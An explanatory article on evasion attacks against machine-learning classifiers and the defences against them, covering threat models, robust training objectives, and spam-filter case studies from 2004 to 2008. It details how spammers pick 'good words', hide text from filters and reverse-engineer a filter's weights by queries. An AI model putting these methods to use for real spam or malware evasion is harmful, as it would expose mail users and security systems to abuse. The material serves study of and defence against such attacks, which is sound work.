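# Evasion attacks on classifiers at decision time and the defences against them, from feature deletion to adversarial training

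## How a trained classifier is attacked, and the mathematics the defences share

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malicious and harmless, or photographs into kinds of object. An evasion attack, or decision-time attack, changes the input so that the finished program gives it the wrong label, without changing the program itself. For example, a spammer may misspell a telltale word, a malware author may pad a file with instructions that never run, or a researcher may shift every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see. The altered input is usually called an adversarial example.

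Research on these attacks began with spam filters in 2004. Many papers date it from 2014, when work on deep neural networks made the phenomenon famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls that date the primary misconception about the field, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) repeats the correction. The 2026 survey still describes attackers by what they know and how much they may change an input, though attacks on large language models, such as prompt injection, rarely involve a small numerical change.

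### From an input to a loss

A classifier does not work on an email or a photograph directly. Software first turns the object into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. For an email this might be one entry per dictionary word, 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not; for an image, the brightness of each pixel. The simplest classifier is linear. It has one weight per feature, and it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

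score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A positive score means label +1 (spam, say) and a negative score means −1. The points with a score of zero form the decision boundary. Multiplying the score by the true label y gives the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. For example, if w = (3, −1, 2), b = −1 and the input x = (1, 0, 0.5) has true label +1, the score w·x + b is 3 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the margin is also 3.

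Training means choosing w and b so that the classifier does well on examples with known labels. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise because it stays flat under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so training instead minimises a loss, a penalty that responds to small changes. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises by one unit for every unit the margin falls below that. Neural networks mostly use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For a linear model with two classes, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write it as log(1 + e^(−margin)). This loss is about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and never reaches zero. Neither loss rises as the margin grows, which makes the worst attack on a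 linear model easy to find.

A deep neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of weighted sums separated by nonlinear steps, and θ stands for all its parameters. When there are more than two classes, the margin becomes the true class's score minus the highest other score.

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss on ordinary inputs and does not account for an attacker. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), concludes that a model that achieves this minimum has solved the problem its designers set, so its failure against an adversary is unsurprising.

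### Attacks on the input and attacks on the training data

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced an early and popular taxonomy that sorts attacks along three axes, with a network intrusion detector as the running example. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not affect training. The second, specificity, runs from attacks on one particular input to attacks meant to cause any mistake. The third is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier, while an availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes useless.

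Causative attacks are now usually called poisoning. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at single words can't tell them apart. If the filter retrains on the harmless version, the advertisement gets through later. In an evasion attack, the spammer rewords the advertisement until the current filter lets it pass, without waiting for the filter to retrain or needing access to the training data.

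The 2010 paper also describes the difference as a game. In the exploratory version, the defender commits to a learning procedure and training produces a classifier. The attacker, who knows as much about the classifier as the setting allows, then supplies the inputs that determine the defender's losses. In the causative version, the attacker also shapes the training data. In both versions, the defender has to choose first, and the attacker breaks the assumption that future inputs will resemble the training examples.

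"Decision-time attack" and "evasion attack" are safer names than "exploratory attack", because the meaning of "exploratory" has changed. In 2006 it covered probing a system for information, and by 2010 it meant exploiting misclassifications without affecting training. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) uses it for attempts to reverse-engineer a classifier and puts evasion under a separate heading.

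### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a description of the attacker, called the threat model. Biggio and Roli divide the threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An evasion attack aims to make a classifier assign the wrong label. A spammer wants only one kind of error, spam classified as legitimate mail. When there are many classes, the attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, such as "speed-limit sign" for a stop sign. Much of the deep-learning literature calls an attack that seeks a particular label "targeted", but in the 2006 taxonomy a targeted attack is one aimed at particular inputs.

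An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these. A black-box attacker can only query the model or use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute on similar data, computing the attack on the substitute and trying the result on the real model. Biggio and Roli call an attack gray-box when the attacker knows the features. They doubt that anyone attacks in complete ignorance, because the attacker must at least know what kind of feature matters. For example, inserting code that never runs gains nothing against a detector that judges programs by their behaviour when running. Researchers often test defences against a white-box attacker because this gives the worst case and because a defence should not rely on secrecy. Miller and colleagues accept that reasoning for the classifier, but find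 it less plausible that the attacker also knows every detail of a separate attack detector running beside it.

The attacker's capability is defined by the perturbation set Δ, the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to one input. Four measures of the size of a change are common. For δ = (−0.5, 0, 0.2), the number of changed features, which many papers write as ℓ0, is 2. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.7. The ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance, is about 0.54, and the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single change, is 0.5. A limit on any of these measures defines a perturbation set, such as changes to at most K words or changes of at most ε per pixel. The choice of measure affects what an attack looks like. On images, as Biggio and Roli describe, ℓ1 attacks alter a few pixels heavily and leave a salt-and-pepper pattern, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks spread a faint disturbance over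 the whole picture.

Real attackers face less uniform limits. Each feature may have its own permitted range. Some features can only increase, since a malware author can add instructions to a program far more safely than remove them. When some changes are harder to make than others, the limit applies to their total difficulty instead of a plain norm. A limit on the number of changed features needs a limit on their values too, because in a linear model an unlimited change to a single feature with nonzero weight can produce any score.

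None of these sets exactly matches the changes that matter in practice. For images, the ℓ∞ limit approximates the changes a person would not notice, but it excludes small rotations, which a person would not mind either. For spam, the changes can be obvious as long as the message still works as an advertisement. Biggio and Roli therefore reject the common idea that an adversarial example has to be the smallest change that fools the classifier. An attacker who can make larger changes will use them to push the input well past the decision boundary.

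### The robust objective

Given a threat model, the defender wants parameters that do well under the worst allowed change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state this as a min–max problem, a form that they trace back to the work of Wald. For n training points, with loss L and a perturbation set Δᵢ for each point, it reads:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : δᵢ ∈ Δᵢ }

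In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the model fixed and finds the allowed change to xᵢ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation trains the model to reduce this attacked loss instead of the ordinary one. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average of the inner maxima is the share of points that some allowed change can make the model misclassify. Robust accuracy is one minus that share.

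The formula has already made a simplification that is easy to miss. An attacker who goes after the whole data set chooses δ₁, …, δₙ together and so maximises a sum. The objective contains a sum of maxima. The two agree when each point has its own perturbation set, whatever the attacker does elsewhere, and when each point's loss depends only on the change to that point:

max over (δ₁, …, δₙ) of Σᵢ Lᵢ(δᵢ) = Σᵢ max over δᵢ of Lᵢ(δᵢ)

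The two sides are equal. The left side is at most the right because no term can exceed its own maximum, and it is at least the right because the attacker can choose the worst change for each point independently.

Treating data points independently means assuming that the attacker's options for one point, and the classifier's decision on it, do not depend on the other points. With a thousand points and ten possible changes to each, this lets the attacker compare 10,000 candidates instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The assumption is separate from the statistical one that the examples are independent draws. Biggio and Roli rely on it in passing when they say that evasion samples can be optimised "one at a time, independently". The points still affect each other in the outer minimisation, because the classifier uses the same parameters for all of them.

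The equality fails when the points share a budget for disturbances. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) argued in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that separate sets, which they call "box-type", make the classifier overly conservative because every point suffers its worst disturbance at once. They instead bounded the disturbances jointly, for instance by requiring their sizes to add up to no more than a constant c. If a spammer has time to change four words across two messages, giving each message its own allowance of four makes the defender prepare for eight changes. The objection is strong for random noise or a single attacker with limited effort, but weaker where every spam message has a sender willing to take trouble over it. The equality also fails when the classifier uses one point to label another, as with web pages that link to each other, because a single change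 then raises several losses.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier the inner maximisation needs no search. A change δ adds w·δ to the score and therefore y(w·δ) to the margin. Since lowering the margin never lowers the hinge or cross-entropy loss, the attacker's best move is to make y(w·δ) as negative as the limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε allows. The largest value that w·δ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. A norm limit treats δ and −δ alike, so the attacker can push the score equally far in either direction, and scaling by ε gives

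worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗

*Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) proves that a linear classifier withstands every change of size up to ε exactly when y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖∗.

The dual norm depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every feature can move by ε against the sign of its weight, so the damage adds up over all features and the dual norm is ℓ1. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best change points directly opposite to w, and the dual norm is also ℓ2. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is ℓ∞. If each unit of change to feature j uses up cⱼ of the limit, the attacker changes the feature with the largest ratio |wⱼ|/cⱼ.

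For w = (3, −1, 2) the three dual norms are 6, about 3.74, and 3. Applied to x = (1, 0, 0.5) with ε = 0.6, they give these results:

| Limit on the change | Attacked input | Fall in margin | New margin | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | (1, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| ℓ1 | (0.4, 0, 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.26 |
| ℓ2 | (0.52, 0.16, 0.18) | 2.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
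| ℓ∞ | (0.4, 0.6, −0.1) | 3.6 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.04 |

At ε = 0.6, only the ℓ∞ attack flips the label. The same ε permits different amounts of change under different norms, so this does not make the classifier more robust to ℓ2 attacks in any useful sense. The ℓ∞ change in the last row has a straight-line length of 1.04, while the ℓ2 attacker is limited to 0.6. The ℓ∞ attacker reaches the boundary at ε = 0.5, the ℓ2 attacker at about 0.80 and the ℓ1 attacker at 1. The last row also contains a value of −0.1, which is impossible if the feature is a word count or a pixel brightness. If the attacker has to stop at zero, the score is −0.4 and the label still flips.

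An ℓ∞ attack gets stronger as the number of features grows. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that changing each of n features by ε can move a linear model's score by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight, so changes too small to matter individually can together change the classification when there are thousands of features. They tested this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

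Because the worst case has a closed form, robust training of a linear model reduces to ordinary minimisation with ε‖w‖∗ subtracted from each margin. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* calls this substitution Optimal Adversarial Training. For the cross-entropy loss and an ℓ∞ limit, the loss at each point is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), which is then averaged. The version Goodfellow and colleagues printed also multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, evidently a slip, since an attack would then lower the loss on points labelled −1. Because the attack term is inside the loss, it has little effect on points with large margins.

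No such general formula exists for deep networks, because their score is not a linear function of the input. The attacker has to search instead, typically by projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that raise the loss and returns to the perturbation set after each one. A harmful change may still exist when the search fails.

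## Spam filters and the first formal attacks, 2004–2005

In the early 2000s many spam filters used naive Bayes, a classifier that learns from past mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. Each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between these two frequencies, and a message's score is the sum of its words' weights plus a constant, which makes naive Bayes a linear classifier. Words typical of spam raise the score and words typical of legitimate mail lower it. As Graham (2003) noted in *So Far, So Good*, a spammer can therefore get past the filter only by using more good words or fewer bad ones.

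Spammers were already trying both. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) listed tricks he had met while writing POPFile, an open-source mail filter. Some spammers added innocent words in white text on a white background, or hid a news story about Iraq inside an invalid HTML tag that mail programs would not display. Others disguised telltale words by putting an invisible HTML comment in the middle of "millionaire", spacing out the letters ("M O R T G A G E") or replacing letters with digits. Better parsing dealt with most of this. POPFile, for example, removed the comments and rejoined the spaced letters. But parsing does not help when spammers add ordinary visible words, because legitimate mail contains them too.

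At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, Graham-Cumming tested whether such words could beat POPFile. He first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then added a web bug, a remote image that tells the sender when someone opens the message, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the copies that had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would carry a spam message past the filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, called this attack impractical and pointed out that blocking remote images defeats it. (The "poisoning" of his title includes what this reference calls evasion.)

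Spammers can find many of the words that make a recipient's filter treat mail as legitimate, because people publish them. Paul Graham had argued in 2002 that spammers could not find these words, since the most innocent ones are the names of a person's friends and the terms of their work, which differ for every recipient. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that he had collected the uncommon words near his email address on the internet, and that about 40% of them were "pure ham", words that his filter associated only with legitimate mail. Collecting words this way was less effective than the web bug but took much less effort.

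Adding common English words to spam also got it past some filters. In the 2004 conference paper *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 variants of one short spam message for each number of added words. With 100 common words added, the filter SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 variants legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. With 100 random dictionary words, it labelled none legitimate and was unsure about 978. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant of both kinds. Graham-Cumming reports that the SpamBayes result was criticised because the test messages had very little header information, and most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers.

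### The spammer's cheapest disguise

These experiments showed that particular tricks worked on particular filters, but not how to compute the best attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) provided a method by treating spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and rewards.

The classifier gains utility from correct labels and loses it from mistakes. Measuring a feature may also reduce utility, although in spam filtering this reduction is negligible. Blocking a legitimate message is worse than letting spam through. In the experiments, a correct label had a utility of 1, a missed spam message −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. At −10, blocking a message gives higher expected utility than letting it through only when the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1.

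The adversary gains utility when a spam message gets through and loses some for every feature it changes. It can't alter legitimate mail. If disguising a message would lose more utility than getting it through would gain, the adversary sends it unchanged. This reflects the fact that a spammer won't rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

Now take a spam message that naive Bayes catches. Its gap is the amount by which its log-odds of being spam exceed the filter's threshold, which is the margin of the previous section. Each possible change to a feature has a gain (how much it lowers the log-odds) and a cost. The adversary wants to

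minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to total gain ≥ gap,

with at most one new value for each feature. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each change is either made in full or not at all. It is a form of the knapsack problem, where one chooses items to pack by weight and value, and it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

Suppose the gap is 3 and the spammer can add three words:

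| Word | Gain in log-odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 1 |
| second | 1.5 | 1 |
| third | 4 | 3 |

Neither of the first two words is enough alone. Together they gain 3.5 at a cost of 2, while the third word gains 4 at a cost of 3. The lowest-cost disguise therefore adds the first two, and the spammer uses it if getting the message through is worth more than 2. Picking words in order of gain per unit of cost gives the same answer here, but it can fail. If the gap were 4, the spammer following that rule would add all three words at a total cost of 5, although the third alone would be enough at a cost of 3.

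Dalvi and colleagues solve the problem with dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. They round the log-odds to whole units and define F(i, w) as the lowest cost of gaining at least w units using only the first i features. For words that the spammer can either add or leave out,

F(i, w) = min { F(i − 1, w), costᵢ + F(i − 1, w − gainᵢ) }.

The cost is 0 when w is zero or less, and infinite when some gain is still needed but no features remain. In half-units, the example has a gap of 6 and gains of 4, 3 and 8. The first word alone can't gain 6, so F(1, 6) is infinite. With two words, adding the second leaves 3 units for the first to supply, so F(2, 6) = 1 + F(1, 3) = 2. The third word would close the gap alone but costs 3, so F(3, 6) is also 2. The running time grows with the product of the gap, counted in units, and the total number of possible feature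 values. When every added word costs the same, the spammer can skip the program and add words in decreasing order of gain.

The adversary can solve this problem separately for each message because, as long as the filter stays fixed, disguising one message does not affect the cost or success of disguising another.

### A classifier that expects the disguise

The classifier's reply is to work backwards. When it receives a message x′, it considers every message x that a spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

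P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the adversary would send as x′

P is the naive Bayes estimate from untampered training data, and P_A is the probability after the adversary has acted. The sum includes x′ itself if a spammer would send it unaltered. The probability of x′ given legitimate mail stays the same, because the adversary doesn't alter legitimate mail.

The correction can be very large. In the example, the disguised message has a score of 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, and ordinary naive Bayes lets it through. Suppose each of the two added words occurs in 1% of spam. According to the model, a spam message without one of these words is 99 times as likely as the same message with it. The original message could have contained both words, only the first, only the second, or neither. Relative to the case with both words, the probabilities of these four cases are 1, 99, 99 and 9,801, which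 add up to 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the score rises from −0.5 to about 8.7, and the classifier blocks the message.

Checking every possible original of a long email would take too long, but Dalvi and colleagues prove a result that shortens the search. If x′ is the cheapest disguise of a spam message, it is also the cheapest disguise of any version of that message with only some of the changes made. The classifier can therefore look for originals by undoing one change at a time. The sum over these single changes is only a lower bound on the full sum, but it worked well in the experiments.

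One test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Getting a message through was worth 20 to the adversary, which allowed it to add about 20 words, add about 200 characters, or replace about 20 words with synonyms. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the results were:

| Attack | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by adversary-aware classifier | Legitimate mail blocked by naive Bayes | Legitimate mail blocked by adversary-aware classifier |
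|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94 | not reported | 2 | not reported |
| added words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Adding words got all 481 spam messages past naive Bayes. The adversary-aware classifier returned the number of missed messages almost exactly to its level before the attack, and did so at the higher penalties too. With a penalty of 1,000, naive Bayes missed 165 messages before the attack and the adversary-aware classifier missed 164 after it. Substituting synonyms was a weaker attack on naive Bayes, but the defence recovered less of the loss.

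### What the defence takes for granted

These results assume that both players know all the costs, the rewards and the naive Bayes model. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, but they think each side could make a rough guess.

A rough guess may not be enough, because the defence also assumes that the spammer believes the filter is ordinary naive Bayes. Suppose that in the example the spammer suspects otherwise and adds the third word instead of the first two. This lowers the ordinary score to −1 at a cost of 3, when a cost of 2 would have been enough to get past ordinary naive Bayes. If these three words are the only ones the spammer can add, the resulting message isn't the lowest-cost disguise of any message. The sum then contains only the message itself, and the adversary-aware classifier lets it through.

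The formula also makes the classifier accept some undisguised spam. If a spam message would be worth disguising, the model predicts that nobody will send it undisguised, so its P_A is zero and the adversary-aware classifier treats it as legitimate, however blatant it is. Dalvi and colleagues note that some legitimate messages that naive Bayes had blocked also get through, since a spammer would be unlikely to send them in that form. But their Ling-Spam figures are for the attacker assumed in the model, and a real inbox also receives spam from careless senders. In *Adversarial classification*, which presents one of several later game models, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) rejected the assumption of shared knowledge as unrealistic in security. They weight each possible original message by the probability that the spammer would disguise it as the message received, whereas Dalvi and colleagues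 allow only zero or one.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so using one would avoid having to assume what each player expects of the other. Dalvi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists when every change either has a unit cost or is impossible. But finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and the number of possible strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Dalvi and colleagues therefore have the players take turns.

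They also simulated many rounds of this on Ling-Spam. In each round, the adversary fitted a naive Bayes model to the classifier's labels from the previous round and computed the best words to add against that model. The adversary-aware classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but its utility kept alternating between two values instead of settling.

This happens because good words lose their effect and then regain it. In one round, the spammer adds the words most typical of legitimate mail to many messages. Those words become common in spam, so a model trained on that round's mail no longer treats them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer drops them. In the next round, they again occur mostly in legitimate mail, the new model treats them as signs of it, and the spammer goes back to them. Retraining means that the messages are no longer independent. The best disguise for each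 message on its own uses much the same words as the others, and using those words in so many messages makes them ineffective.

### Learning a filter's weights from its answers

Real spammers can open an account behind a filter and send it test messages, though they don't see its weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how much an attacker can achieve this way. Their black-box attacker knows the features and how undesirable each change would be to the attacker, but gets only a label from each query.

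They named the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier labels malicious, one that it labels harmless, and a base input x^a, the message the spammer would most like to send. The cost of any other input x is

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ^a|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The goal is to find the cheapest input that the classifier labels harmless. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable if the attacker can always do this with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. It is ACRE k-learnable if the attacker can always get within a factor k of the lowest cost. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole decision boundary.

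For a linear classifier whose features can take any numerical value, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker starts from the malicious input and changes its features one at a time to match the harmless one. At some point the label flips. The inputs just before and just after the flip form a sign witness: they differ in a single feature and have different labels, so they reveal whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. This takes at most one query per feature.
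2. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels, so the attacker can set the size of this first weight to 1. By repeatedly halving an interval, the attacker finds an input almost exactly on the boundary, then moves the feature by one unit to get an input whose score is about 1 above the threshold.
3. From there, the attacker performs a line search on each other feature, changing it by larger and larger amounts until the label flips and then narrowing down the point where this happens. If a change of t is needed, the weight has a size of about 1/t. If even a very large change in either direction has no effect, the attacker treats the weight as zero.
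4. The attacker picks the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost and changes only that one, starting from x^a, until the label flips.

If the weights are (3, −1, 2), as in the previous section, and the witness concerns the first feature, rescaling gives (1, −1/3, 2/3). From an input one unit above the threshold, the second feature has to rise by 3 to flip the label, and the third has to fall by 1.5. The attacker can calculate the remaining weights from these two distances. If a unit change counts the same in every feature, the attacker changes the first feature, as a white-box attacker would under an ℓ1 limit.

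Lowd and Meek prove that this method comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest cost for any ε > 0. In their terms, linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear costs. Reducing ε adds few queries, because the number in each line search grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

Line searches are impossible when each feature is Boolean, such as a word that is either present or absent, and deciding whether a given feature has a sign witness is then NP-complete. Lowd and Meek show that an attacker can still evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes are weighted equally. The attacker starts with the harmless message and treats its many differences from the desired spam message as changes to that spam message. The attacker then undoes any change that isn't needed to keep the harmless label, and replaces any two changes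 with a single new one if the message is still labelled harmless. The search stops when neither step is possible.

To see why this gives a factor of 2, suppose that the changes must lower the score by 10 and that the best solution uses 5 changes. At least one of those 5 must lower it by 2 or more. Suppose also that the attacker's message still has 11 changes and needs all of them. The ten strongest then lower the score by less than 10 in total, so the two weakest of the 11 must each lower it by less than 1. The attacker could have replaced those two with the single change that lowers it by at least 2, so the search can't have stopped there. The full proof also covers changes that the two solutions have in common.

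### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean attack on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy (maxent) model, which chooses its weights to separate the two classes directly. The filters used almost 290,000 features and were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by volunteers. Lowd and Meek set both to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attribute partly to inconsistent labelling.

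The simulated spammer could add or remove only words from a list: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most frequent in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words from among the filter's features. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list. The medians were:

| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to optimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
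| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maxent | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 frequent words | naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 frequent words | maxent | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | maxent | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

In every case, the median attack changed at most 17% more words than the optimum, and the worst changed 50% more, within the proven factor of 2. Attacks using the short word lists needed less than a tenth as many queries as those using the dictionary, but changed a few more words.

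These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maxent runs that failed at the first step, where the attacker never found a sign witness. At that stage, the attacker could swap any words in the body of the two starting messages, but not the subject line or headers, and in these runs the other features determined the label too strongly. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could get around this by also changing the subject or by starting from another pair of messages.

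The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. Even 9,000 test messages is a lot for disguising one advertisement, and the worst run against naive Bayes took almost 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse and thought that knowledge of email could considerably reduce the number of queries.

### Words that work for many messages

A spammer can use fewer queries by looking for words that help any message get past the filter. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, from the same year, used the same Hotmail data to measure how many such words are needed to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

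They began with passive attacks, in which the spammer gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, since so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English helped, but most sources required more than 1,000 of them. Words that were also rare in spam worked best, and a spammer can find these by comparing public texts with a public spam archive. With Reuters news as the source of ordinary English, about 112 words were enough against naive Bayes, but maxent required 735. With Usenet messages, naive Bayes required 257 and maxent only 149. The best source for one filter was the worst for the other, so a spammer without feedback would have to guess which filter was in use.

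When the attacker could send test queries, 30 words were enough against either filter. The attacker finds a message that the filter only just labels as spam and adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that flips the label is a good word, and further comparisons identify the strongest ones. The attacker can then add the same words to any number of advertisements without repeating the queries, even though the filter judges each message separately.

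At the same rate of blocked legitimate mail, maxent missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. But its strongest good word supplied about 63% of the weight needed to get the median blocked spam message through, compared with about 13% for the strongest word in naive Bayes. Comparing the two filters only on ordinary mail would not have revealed that maxent was more vulnerable to good words.

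In Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, frequent retraining was an effective remedy, especially when they duplicated the most recent examples to give them more weight. Graham-Cumming drew the same lesson from the research of these years, and added that spammers should get no feedback from web bugs, delivery reports or server errors. A public email service can't fully prevent feedback, because a spammer can open an account there. Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game also suggests that retraining on the newest mail could make words that were useless last month valuable again.

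### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features works because the attacker has to find only one weight per feature of a linear classifier. A curved boundary can be far harder to reconstruct, but *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker often doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary to evade the classifier.

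They studied classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a sphere around normal traffic. The number of queries needed to reconstruct a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but it takes only polynomially many to find an evasion whose weighted ℓ1 distance from the attacker's original input is close to the smallest possible.

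The reason is easiest to see when the malicious region is the convex one. All inputs within a given ℓ1 cost of the attacker's preferred input form a diamond-shaped body with two corners per feature. If the classifier labels every corner malicious, then by convexity everything inside is malicious too, so evasion must cost more than that. If it labels any corner harmless, the attacker has found an evasion at that cost. Each test therefore narrows the range that contains the lowest evasion cost. If the upper bound on that cost starts at 16 times the lower bound, five rounds bring them within 10% of each other, with at most two queries per feature in each round. A refined version of this search also needs fewer queries on linear classifiers than Lowd and Meek's method.

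The guarantee applies to a fixed classifier and an attacker who can query any point in feature space. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may not be able to do this. A spammer can only submit actual emails, and some combinations of feature values may not correspond to any possible email.

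## Learning to withstand deleted features, 2006–2008

A classifier that relies heavily on one feature fails when that feature disappears. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, proposed a training method that stops any small group of features from deciding the label. They meant it to handle features that disappear for other reasons as well as those that spammers delete. The word "hurricane" may be a reliable sign of spam in the training mail and then drop out of use. Pixels in a digital camera or sensors in a network may die over time. In all these cases the designer can't know in advance which features will be missing.

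Globerson and Roweis therefore prepared for the worst case, in which an attacker who knows the trained weights may delete up to K features from each input by setting their values to zero. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the attacker's problem was NP-hard, and the defence depended on what the spammer believed about the filter. When every change is a deletion and each counts equally toward the limit, the attacker's best move is easy to compute, and the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker believes.

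### The worst deletion for one point

The margin of a linear classifier is a sum with one term per feature. Feature j contributes cⱼ = y·wⱼ·xⱼ, and deleting it removes exactly that amount. (The constant b is the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1 and that the attacker can't delete.) The attacker therefore deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If s is the sum of those K contributions, the worst-case hinge loss is

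max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s).

Take the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1) with label +1, and compare two sets of weights when the attacker may delete one feature:

| Weights | Margin | Largest contribution | Margin after deletion | Hinge loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Ordinary hinge loss is zero for both, so it gives no reason to prefer the even weights. The worst-case loss does.

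Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ (worst-case hinge loss of point i).

This is the usual objective of a support vector machine (SVM) with the worst-case loss in place of the ordinary one. The regulariser ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, and C determines how much the losses count relative to it.

The regulariser already favours the even weights in the table, since ½‖w‖² is 0.5 for them and 1.46 for the uneven ones. But it does not account for how much each feature contributes to the margin. Suppose the only training point is x = (3, 1, 1, 1), again with label +1, and C is at least 0.35. The SVM's weights are then (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12), the smallest that give a margin of 1. The first feature supplies three quarters of that margin, and deleting it leaves 0.25. With K = 1, the robust objective instead gives (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the largest feature has the smallest weight. Every feature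 now contributes 1/3, and the margin is still 1 after any single deletion.

### From a game to a quadratic program

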